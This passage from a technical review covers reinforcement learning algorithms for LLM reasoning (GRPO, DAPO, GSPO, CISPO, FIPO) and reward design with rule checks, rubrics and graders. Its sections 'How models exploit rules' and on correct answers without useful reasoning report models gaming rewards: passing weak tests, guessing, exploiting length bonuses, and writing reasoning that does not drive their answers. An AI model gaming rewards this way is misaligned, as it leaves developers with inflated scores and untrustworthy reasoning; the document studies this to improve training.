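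Those guesses are poor when a model revises its solution as it writes. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of its R1 report, DeepSeek points out that a model may later contradict what it wrote. A wrong first attempt is then a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right.

### GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no value model. It samples G rollouts for each question and gives every token in rollout i the same advantage:

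A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If seven of the eight were correct, each correct rollout would get +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. GRPO uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, which it averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts.

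DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. At λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but at λ = 1.0 it came close. This fits the formula for A_t, in which λ = 1 reduces the value model to a baseline. Most of GRPO's lead in this test therefore came from a poor default setting for PPO. GRPO still used less memory and computation, because it doesn't need a second large network, and it had no λ to tune.

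The two algorithms also handle the KL penalty differently. PPO typically subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the answer. An average penalty of 0.001 per token, for example, would add up to 0.1 over 100 tokens but 10 over 10,000, far more than the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek suggests that this can keep answers from getting longer. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead, and DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy so that the penalty would not keep the model close to its starting point throughout a long run.

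### Entropy collapse

Early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero fell short. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model, reached 30% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% after RL on the same base model. The paper describes several causes, including entropy collapse, in which the policy quickly concentrated its probability on a few tokens and the rollouts for some questions became almost identical. Exploration then stops, and groups of identical rollouts provide no training signal.

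The team attributed part of the problem to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. In a change called Clip-Higher, the team raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. A token that reached the upper limit with every batch of rollouts would need 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

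DAPO combines this with four other changes, which the team added one after another.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

The first change addressed a faulty reward that penalized sound reasoning cut off by the length limit as much as a wrong answer. A gradual penalty later replaced this, starting at 16,384 tokens and reaching one full point at 20,480. Dynamic sampling discards questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

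*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that dynamic sampling requires more computation because the model writes more answers. The extra sampling need not slow training, because the slowest rollouts usually determine how long sampling takes. The DAPO team reached the same score faster with dynamic sampling than without it. The table gives only one score for each step, on a contest of 30 problems, so the gains of one to three points may be noise, but the total gain of 20 points is much less likely to be.

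Keeping entropy high isn't enough. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewarded entropy directly and found that GRPO collapsed even sooner than it did without the bonus. The bonus raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost" along with useful ones such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

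The alternative first removes tokens that are less than 2% as likely as the most likely token. It then keeps training from pushing the probabilities of the remaining rare tokens toward zero when they appear in wrong rollouts. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.17%, 2.66 points above earlier methods. A run with a 32-billion-parameter model stayed stable for 3,000 steps and 81,204 GPU-hours.

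### Two biases in GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) found that GRPO's formula may have contributed to the growing length of R1-Zero's answers. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens receives a tenth as much penalty per token as one of 500. Training therefore favors longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct.

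Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the improvement in reward slowed. Dr. GRPO reduced this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. Answers still got longer as the reward rose, so the bias explains only part of the growth. Replications of R1-Zero with PPO don't rule out the bias as a cause, because Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

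The length bias does more harm to some starting models than to others. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), GRPO's weighting made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to a single prompt varied widely in length. A similar-sized model distilled from R1 already wrote long answers of more even length, and its training was stable.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. In groups of eight answers, a question with one correct answer gets about 1.5 times the weight of a question with four. This weighting departs from the aim of maximizing average reward, but it may help on hard questions, where the ordinary gradient is weakest. It is of little use on questions the model already answers correctly almost every time.

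### Changing the ratio

Many large models, including DeepSeek-V3, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token activates only some of the network's parts, called experts. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 48-layer Qwen model with this design. After each update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same rollout changed. This made the token ratios fluctuate so much that GRPO could not converge properly. Alibaba's Qwen team had previously solved this by recording which experts the old policy used and forcing the new policy to use them too, which required extra memory and communication.

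The new algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole rollout:

s = [ π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ]^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. The exponent keeps the ratio manageable. If every token in a 10,000-token answer had a ratio of 1.001, their product would be about 22,000, but s would be 1.001. GSPO's limits are correspondingly narrow, at 0.9997 and 1.0004, and it clips entire rollouts. It excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it reached higher accuracy with the same training compute and no longer needed the recorded experts.

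Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more sensible ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on a model from the same family by removing the ratio as a weight and keeping only the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, as expected, since any rollout within the clipping limits has a weight within 0.04% of 1. GSPO probably works because it skips rollouts whose probability has changed too much. One drawback, described in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), is that a single ratio for the whole answer obscures differences between tokens.

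CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, takes nearly the opposite approach and keeps every token. Its objective averages

sg[ clip(w_t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) ] · A_i · log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where sg (stop-gradient) means that the algorithm treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number. Suppose the word "wait" appears in a correct rollout and its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02. PPO ignores the token from then on, while CISPO keeps reinforcing it with a capped weight. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the cap introduces some bias in exchange for less noise.

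According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a full reinforcement learning run with CISPO took three weeks on 512 GPUs, with rental costs of about $530,000. MiniMax later adapted CISPO for the models described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites the ScaleRL study by Khatri and colleagues, in which CISPO had the highest projected performance ceiling of the recent algorithms compared.

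### Which tokens deserve the credit?

GRPO and its variants still give a comma the same advantage as the decisive step in a proof. *FIPO* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, describes a way to tell them apart without a value model. For each token, it adds up how much training has changed the probabilities of that token and those after it:

F_t = Σ_{k ≥ t} γ^(k−t) [ log π_θ(y_k | x, y_<k) − log π_old(y_k | x, y_<k) ]

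For each token, F_t is a sum over the tokens that come after it, and it is higher when the policy has made them more likely. The factor γ halves a later token's weight in the sum for every 32 tokens of distance. The algorithm multiplies the token's advantage by e^(F_t), clipped to between 1 and 1.2, so a token that leads into text the policy now favors can count up to 20% more, in wrong rollouts as well as right ones. The sum omits tokens whose probability has grown by a factor of about ten or more. A run without this filter collapsed around step 70.

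FIPO outperformed DAPO when both used the same base model and training problems, raising pass@1 from 50% to 56% on AIME 2024 and from 38% to 43% on AIME 2025. Average answer length grew from about 4,000 tokens to over 10,000. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm*, the DAPO model stopped at the first answer it found, while the FIPO model then checked its answer with another method.

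It is less clear that better credit assignment caused the gain. F_t measures what training has recently reinforced, which may not be sound reasoning. It is zero for every token on the first update from each batch, so FIPO and DAPO make the same update at that step. The longer answers could also account for much of the improvement. The team used one training set and evaluated mostly on mathematics. It did not expect the gains to carry over to programming, and it expected a model that learns from a larger teacher to do better than one trained this way.

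### Sampling quickly with the right probabilities

A training step can't finish until its longest rollout does, unless sampling and training overlap. DeepSeek generated rollouts with vLLM, a program built for fast text generation. To speed up the longest ones, the model drafted several tokens ahead and then checked them. DeepSeek also duplicated the busiest experts, ran code tests while other work continued, and moved idle models out of GPU memory. For the updates, it packed rollouts of different lengths together to reduce the computation wasted on padding.

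These algorithms and engineering changes matter more when answers are long. MiniMax trained versions of M1 with answer limits of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, and the 80,000-token version did better on complex mathematics and programming.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting the sampler continue with older weights while the trainer updates the model, so the rollouts come from an older version of the policy. A second mismatch occurs even when the weights are identical, because fast sampling programs and training programs do the arithmetic differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the causes, including differences in numerical precision and in the implementation of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another.

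Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.61. If the algorithm uses the sampler's probability as π_old, the ratio is 1.22, and PPO clips the token before any learning has happened. Developers therefore usually recompute the old probabilities with the training software, as Zheng and colleagues note. This corrects the starting ratio, but the rollouts still come from a slightly different distribution than the trainer's, which *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) calls an unintended off-policy bias.

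The common correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio π_train/π_sampler, typically capped at 2. A stricter version discards tokens whose ratio exceeds the cap. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token.

No single correction suits both mismatches. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the numerical difference stays roughly constant during training, while the lag grows with the size of the updates. With a low-precision sampler, another per-token correction called score centering worked best alone. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering performed worse alone and had to be combined with importance sampling.

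### A new algorithm or longer runs?

There is little evidence that a new algorithm was decisive. Well-tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO in DeepSeek's test, and Havrilla and colleagues had earlier found only small differences between PPO and simpler methods such as expert iteration. *FIPO* describes its result as on par with recent PPO-based methods, although some of those start with a value model already trained on long reasoning. Plain GRPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME score from near 0% to 30%, and DAPO's changes added another 20 points. Lambert argues that many of these algorithms can be tuned to a given task, and that the training data matters most.

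Instability was still an obstacle. Zheng and colleagues report that once GRPO had collapsed on a large model, returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings often did not save the run. R1-Zero's accuracy was still rising after 8,000 steps, so if training had collapsed at step 1,000, researchers would not have seen most of the gain. The new methods probably helped mainly by making such long runs affordable and keeping them from failing. A direct test of this would run well-tuned PPO for 10,000 steps on a base model as strong as DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek's published comparison used a far smaller model.

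## Which reward designs worked?

Every algorithm from PPO to FIPO increases the reward, whatever it measures. The rewards behind the large gains in mathematics and programming came mostly from simple programs that compared an answer with a known one or ran tests. Since 2025 researchers have also used language models to grade work that no simple program can check, such as medical advice and proofs.

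### Building the check

For mathematics, the program first has to find the answer in a long text. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which gave RLVR its name, describes the Allen Institute for AI's method for its Tülu 3 models. On GSM8K, the program takes the last number in the output. On MATH, it looks in three places, including between the last two dollar signs, which mark a formula. Checking three places instead of one sometimes raised reported test scores by up to 10 points, so a program that checks only one place can reject many correct answers. A model trained with such a program may improve partly by learning where to put its answer.

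The program must then check whether two answers are equal. Plain text matching would reject 0.5 when the known answer is 1/2. DeepSeek used algebra software to compare expressions when it selected solutions for R1's first supervised fine-tuning stage. For some later examples, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge the answer against the known one, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

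Programming problems need hidden tests, because a model that can see the tests can write code that passes only those. Contest websites do not publish theirs, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 problems from two such sites. Some inputs were large enough to make slow solutions exceed the time limit. DeepSeek used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that incorrect submissions failed.

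Developers often add simpler checks. Tülu 3 received 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −10 for an output that did not finish within the length limit. R1's language reward was the share of words in its chain of thought in the target language. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model without this reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued.

### Tülu 3's gains

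The Allen Institute applied RLVR after SFT and preference training, using PPO with a KL penalty. The prompts were 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The table gives scores in percent before and after RLVR.

| Benchmark | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
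| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IF-Eval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

These gains are no larger than those of earlier studies, and the institute chose the final 8B checkpoint for its scores on MATH and IF-Eval, which biases those two rows upward. The institute suggests that the 70B model did not improve on GSM8K because it already scored close to the maximum. That cannot explain the small gain on MATH, where the model still failed more than a third of the problems. A more likely reason is that this run used a low learning rate and the policy changed little, with a KL divergence that stayed well below 1.

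R1-Zero and Tülu 3 used almost the same reward for mathematics, but R1-Zero's gains were many times larger. A checkable reward was therefore not enough by itself to produce gains that large. R1-Zero also had a stronger base model and harder problems, and it allowed answers at least 16 times as long.

### Why a rule survives long training

A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and optimization moves the policy's outputs away from that text. A rule scores a given answer the same way no matter how far the policy has moved. Rules still make mistakes, but the kind of mistake matters more than how many there are.

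Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and the check accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of correct ones. The expected reward is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − m)p

If the check's mistakes are random, the policy can raise its reward only by giving right answers more often. A check that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones weakens the training signal by a fifth, but the signal still favors right answers. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the policy can instead raise its reward by writing the kind of wrong answer that the check accepts. A reward model that overrates certain phrasings has many such patterns, while a program that compares whole numbers has few.

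DeepSeek published a plot of reward hacking with R1's helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 training steps, the reward rose while pass@1 on Codeforces problems fell. The drop was at most eight percentage points, because the plotted scale runs only from 0.28 to 0.36. DeepSeek attributes it to biases in the reward model, but this reward never measured programming ability, so some of the decline may be ordinary forgetting. R1-Zero, which used rule-based rewards, was still improving after 8,000 steps, but on different tasks.

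*Tulu 3* offers a closer comparison. On GSM8K, training on the rule alone worked better than adding a reward model's score, which mostly made the results noisier. Training on a rule could still cause overoptimization. With weaker KL penalties, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but got worse at skills the rule didn't check.

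### How models exploit rules

Weak tests are the most obvious gap. A program that gives the wrong output on 1% of random inputs will pass 21 random tests, the average number in the APPS benchmark, 81% of the time. DeepSeek's selection of tests reduces this problem, but it relies on mistakes in past contest submissions, and a model may make different mistakes.

Some answers are easy to guess. R1's science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess earned the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare.

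A check may also cover only part of the task. The Tülu 3 programs verify whether a response meets a constraint such as a word limit, but not whether it is good. The institute found cases of overoptimization on prompts with these constraints.

Extra terms in the reward can create new gaps between what is rewarded and what developers want. Many developers add a bonus for short answers because reasoning models tend to write more than they need to. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one such bonus on Qwen2.5-7B. The reward kept rising while answers shrank, until the model was mostly giving memorized answers. It scored 63.4% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 78.2% for GRPO without the bonus. With a different length penalty, both the reward and the answer length collapsed.

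Under Kimi k1.5's length reward formula, correct answers gain or lose a little depending on their length, while wrong answers lose points if they are longer than the midpoint between the shortest and longest answers in their group. If every answer in a group is wrong, ordinary RLVR provides no training signal. The length reward can still score shorter wrong answers above longer ones, so on the hardest problems the model learns only to be brief.

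Wang and colleagues' solution was to multiply instead of add:

reward = R · [1 + α c (s + d)]

Here R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is a conciseness score from a small reward model. The weight α sets the size of the bonus, s shrinks during training, and d is larger for questions that are easy for the model. A wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. Across five benchmarks, this reward raised average accuracy by 8.1% relative to plain GRPO and shortened answers by 19.9%. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the reduction in length.

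### Correct answers without useful reasoning

Uesato and colleagues found wrong steps in some solutions with correct answers. A model might also write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and matrix operations.

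Their first measure is causal importance. They cut off the chain of thought after k of its T tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer it had originally given. The score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A score near zero means that the model would have given the same answer without most of its reasoning.

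The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning makes sense to another reader. The researchers removed the answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. If both attempts produced the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

RLVR improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. In one matrix task, the trained model wrote only a general plan and none of the intermediate matrices. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

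A low causal importance score is ambiguous. A model that works out the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it would score at most about 0.07 (using natural logarithms), and Yu and colleagues treat scores below 0.15 as low. Their more convincing evidence comes from also training the same model to answer without reasoning. Training with reasoning gave accuracy 18 points higher on tasks where at least one measure was high, but about the same accuracy where both were low.

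On eight tasks with scores near zero, SFT on 64 worked explanations before RLVR raised final causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward instead generally improved both and left accuracy about the same.

The results show that higher accuracy after RLVR is poor evidence that a model uses the reasoning it writes. But they cover models with at most 7 billion parameters, on many tasks that the models could learn without reasoning, so they do not show that R1's long solutions to olympiad problems play no part in reaching its answers.

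### Choosing the problems

A check provides no training signal on problems that the model always or never solves. Developers therefore select problems by difficulty, as DAPO's dynamic sampling does.

Developers can filter problems once before training or continuously during it. Filtering once takes less compute, but the selection becomes outdated as the model improves. It can also discard good problems. For example, if a model solves certain problems 5% of the time, a filter that drops every problem with no success in eight attempts would discard about 66% of these problems, although the model could still learn a lot from them.

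A problem's difficulty also doesn't show whether its check is reliable. A model that guesses among four options succeeds with probability p = 0.25, so the variance of its reward, p(1 − p), is 0.19, three quarters of the maximum. A difficulty filter would keep that question, even though training on it mostly rewards luck. But a filter that drops problems the model never solves may also remove some whose reference answer is wrong.

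### Rubrics

For much useful work, there is no single correct answer to match. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the answer key with a checklist for each prompt. A language model reads the response and marks each item as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of items met:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets item j and 0 if not, and w_j is the item's weight. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and warnings about common mistakes 0.9. With a single item that checks for the right answer, this is ordinary RLVR.

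One training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items (using the formula and recommending 150), three important ones, one optional one and one warning, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that applied the formula correctly, used the patient's data, explained the test result and then recommended all 780 units could still score 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. GRPO would make that response less likely if others in its group scored higher, but not if they were all equally dangerous.

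Gunjal and colleagues used this approach to train Qwen2.5-7B on medicine and science, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. In these runs, the judge received the rubric but returned one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
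|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Reward: judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Reward: rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Reward: rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Reward: rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Reward: rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about eight points, and generating the rubric from a reference answer added another four. The details of the rubric mattered less. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the warnings made no difference. Using only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%.

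GPT-4o mini also graded the main evaluations, so some of these gains may come from the model learning what this judge scores highly rather than how to give better advice. GPQA Diamond mostly avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice. On that benchmark, the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on plain ratings.

Rubrics can also supplement answer matching. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize unsound steps in mathematics, which answer matching would accept.

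### Graders for facts and proofs

A grader has to recognize errors, which is difficult even in short factual answers. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the novel *1984* was published in 1949. An answer that it was written in 1949 seems to match the document but is wrong, since George Orwell wrote it in 1948. The paper's reward model first judges whether each sentence of an answer agrees with the supporting documents, then reasons about whether it is true.

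The grader's best F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was only 0.34, compared with 0.26 for a model trained to judge whole answers. F1 balances missed errors against false alarms. Reinforcement learning initially made the grader worse because about 87% of the labels were "correct", so it was usually rewarded for predicting "correct". It improved only after Ma and colleagues added a reward for catching errors and a penalty for missing them.

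Even so, training a model against this grader and a second one for usefulness improved correctness by up to 30.3%. An inaccurate grader can still help if its mistakes are hard to exploit, as the formula for random errors suggests. It is unclear whether a model would learn to exploit this grader's mistakes over thousands of training steps.

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training. Its *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained to grade them. The grader lists the problems in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a serious flaw. If only the score were rewarded, the grader could give a bad proof the right score but list errors that didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed errors were real.

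DeepSeek rewarded the proof-writing model for the quality of its proofs and for assessing them accurately. As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade, so DeepSeek ran the grader many times on new proofs and used the results to train the grader further. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used a lot of computation at test time to generate, check and revise proofs, so these scores don't show how much the training reward contributed.

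## What must the model know before reinforcement learning starts?

One explanation for the timing of the large gains is that base models had become good enough for reinforcement learning to work. This must be partly true, since a model needs some successes to learn from. But DeepSeekMath gained only about five points on MATH despite starting near 50%, so a decent starting score on similar problems isn't enough for large gains. Since 2025, several studies have applied the same reinforcement learning to different starting models, which allows a more specific answer.

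### Size and distillation

DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning failed on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters but succeeded at 32 billion and above. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* concludes that the success of reinforcement learning on a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and advises other researchers to test the method on large models.

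Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that DeepSeek also tested, is an exception to these failures. It is about the same size as the smallest model that failed, which had 7 billion parameters, yet it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek does not name the failed model or give its scores, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but Qwen2-Math-7B's extra training on mathematics is the obvious candidate.

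Distillation provides stronger evidence that size was not the main obstacle. DeepSeek trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B directly with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It also fine-tuned a separate copy of that model, and several smaller models, on the 800,000 examples it had produced for R1, without reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@1 in percent. LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

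| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

On AIME, the distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters both outscored the directly trained model with 32 billion. A small model can therefore carry out long reasoning and benefit from it. Finding this way of reasoning through its own samples seems to be harder, and depends on how the model behaves when reinforcement learning starts.

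The comparison leaves out the computation used to train R1, the far larger teacher. DeepSeek's direct run could also have been better, but DAPO later reached only 50% on AIME from the same base model. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the efficient choice for small models, and that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Checking and backtracking

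*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO, with four rollouts per puzzle. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

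The models' starting scores were similar, so they do not explain the gap. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to count four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Qwen's scores rose sharply around step 30, as its answers became much longer and it checked and backtracked more. Llama rarely checked or backtracked at any point in training.

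To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when the solutions displayed all four habits, and did just as well when they displayed the habits but reached wrong answers. When the solutions contained empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of the same length as the real reasoning, Llama stayed at 30–35%.

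The result with wrong answers makes sense, because the reward can teach a model which answers are right but can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks. The placeholder result shows that a longer answer is not enough. In the model that had learned all four habits, training made checking and backtracking more common, but subgoals and backward reasoning less common.

To test whether the Countdown solutions had prepared Llama for only this one game, Gandhi and colleagues also continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages that contained the habits and, as a control, on pages that mostly lacked them. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, and a larger Qwen model rewrote both in the same format of question, reasoning and answer. Llama matched Qwen after training on the pages with the habits, but improved little after training on the control pages. Because the same model rewrote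 both sets, its writing style can't explain the difference.

The experiment is good evidence that these habits mattered for Countdown, which mostly requires searching through combinations. The researchers expect other tasks to depend on other habits.

### Repairing a base model with mid-training

Llama also did badly on competition mathematics. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same two models with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Qwen improved on every benchmark they tracked. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It typically began with a final answer and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. DeepSeek's small models had also become repetitive as their answers grew longer, so their failure may have had more to do with pretraining than with size.

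The researchers then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of different kinds of text before applying the same reinforcement learning. Text quality mattered a great deal. Two collections of mathematical web pages, FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro, improved the base model's scores by similar amounts, but only MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains in reinforcement learning. After mid-training on FineMath-4plus, Llama still fell into repetition.

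Making long worked solutions 10% of the mix raised scores further but destabilized reinforcement learning, with sudden jumps in answer length and drops in accuracy. The most effective remedy was to raise the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 after 200 steps and 8,192 after 320. Short worked solutions helped only when instructions and responses made up 1% of the mix.

Tests of the base model did not measure the full benefit of mid-training. Llama scored about the same after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training, but the 100-billion-token version did better after reinforcement learning.

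The full recipe trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly from filtered mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion tokens that included worked solutions. The first stage raised the 3-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score from 7.4% to 22.4%, and the second stage raised it to 25.8% in the version with long solutions. After reinforcement learning, this version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

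However, about 30% of the tokens in that second stage were long solutions distilled from reasoning models such as R1. Llama was therefore partly imitating models that reinforcement learning had already improved. A version with only short solutions finished slightly behind, mainly on the harder benchmarks, so distillation probably accounts for a small part of the gain.

Wang and colleagues needed more than 20,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues. One likely reason is that Countdown requires little beyond arithmetic and a habit of searching, while competition mathematics also requires a lot of knowledge.

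### How much exposure is enough?

Alibaba and Meta have not published their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot say exactly what Qwen was trained on that Llama was not. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. A program creates a set of quantities that depend on one another, and a template turns them into a word problem about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right.

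Researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations) and measured pass@1 and pass@128.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model usually failed on these but solved some within 128 attempts. The researchers call this range the model's "edge of competence". A problem the model solves 1% of the time, for instance, has a pass@128 of 72%, so training will occasionally find a success even though a single attempt almost always fails.

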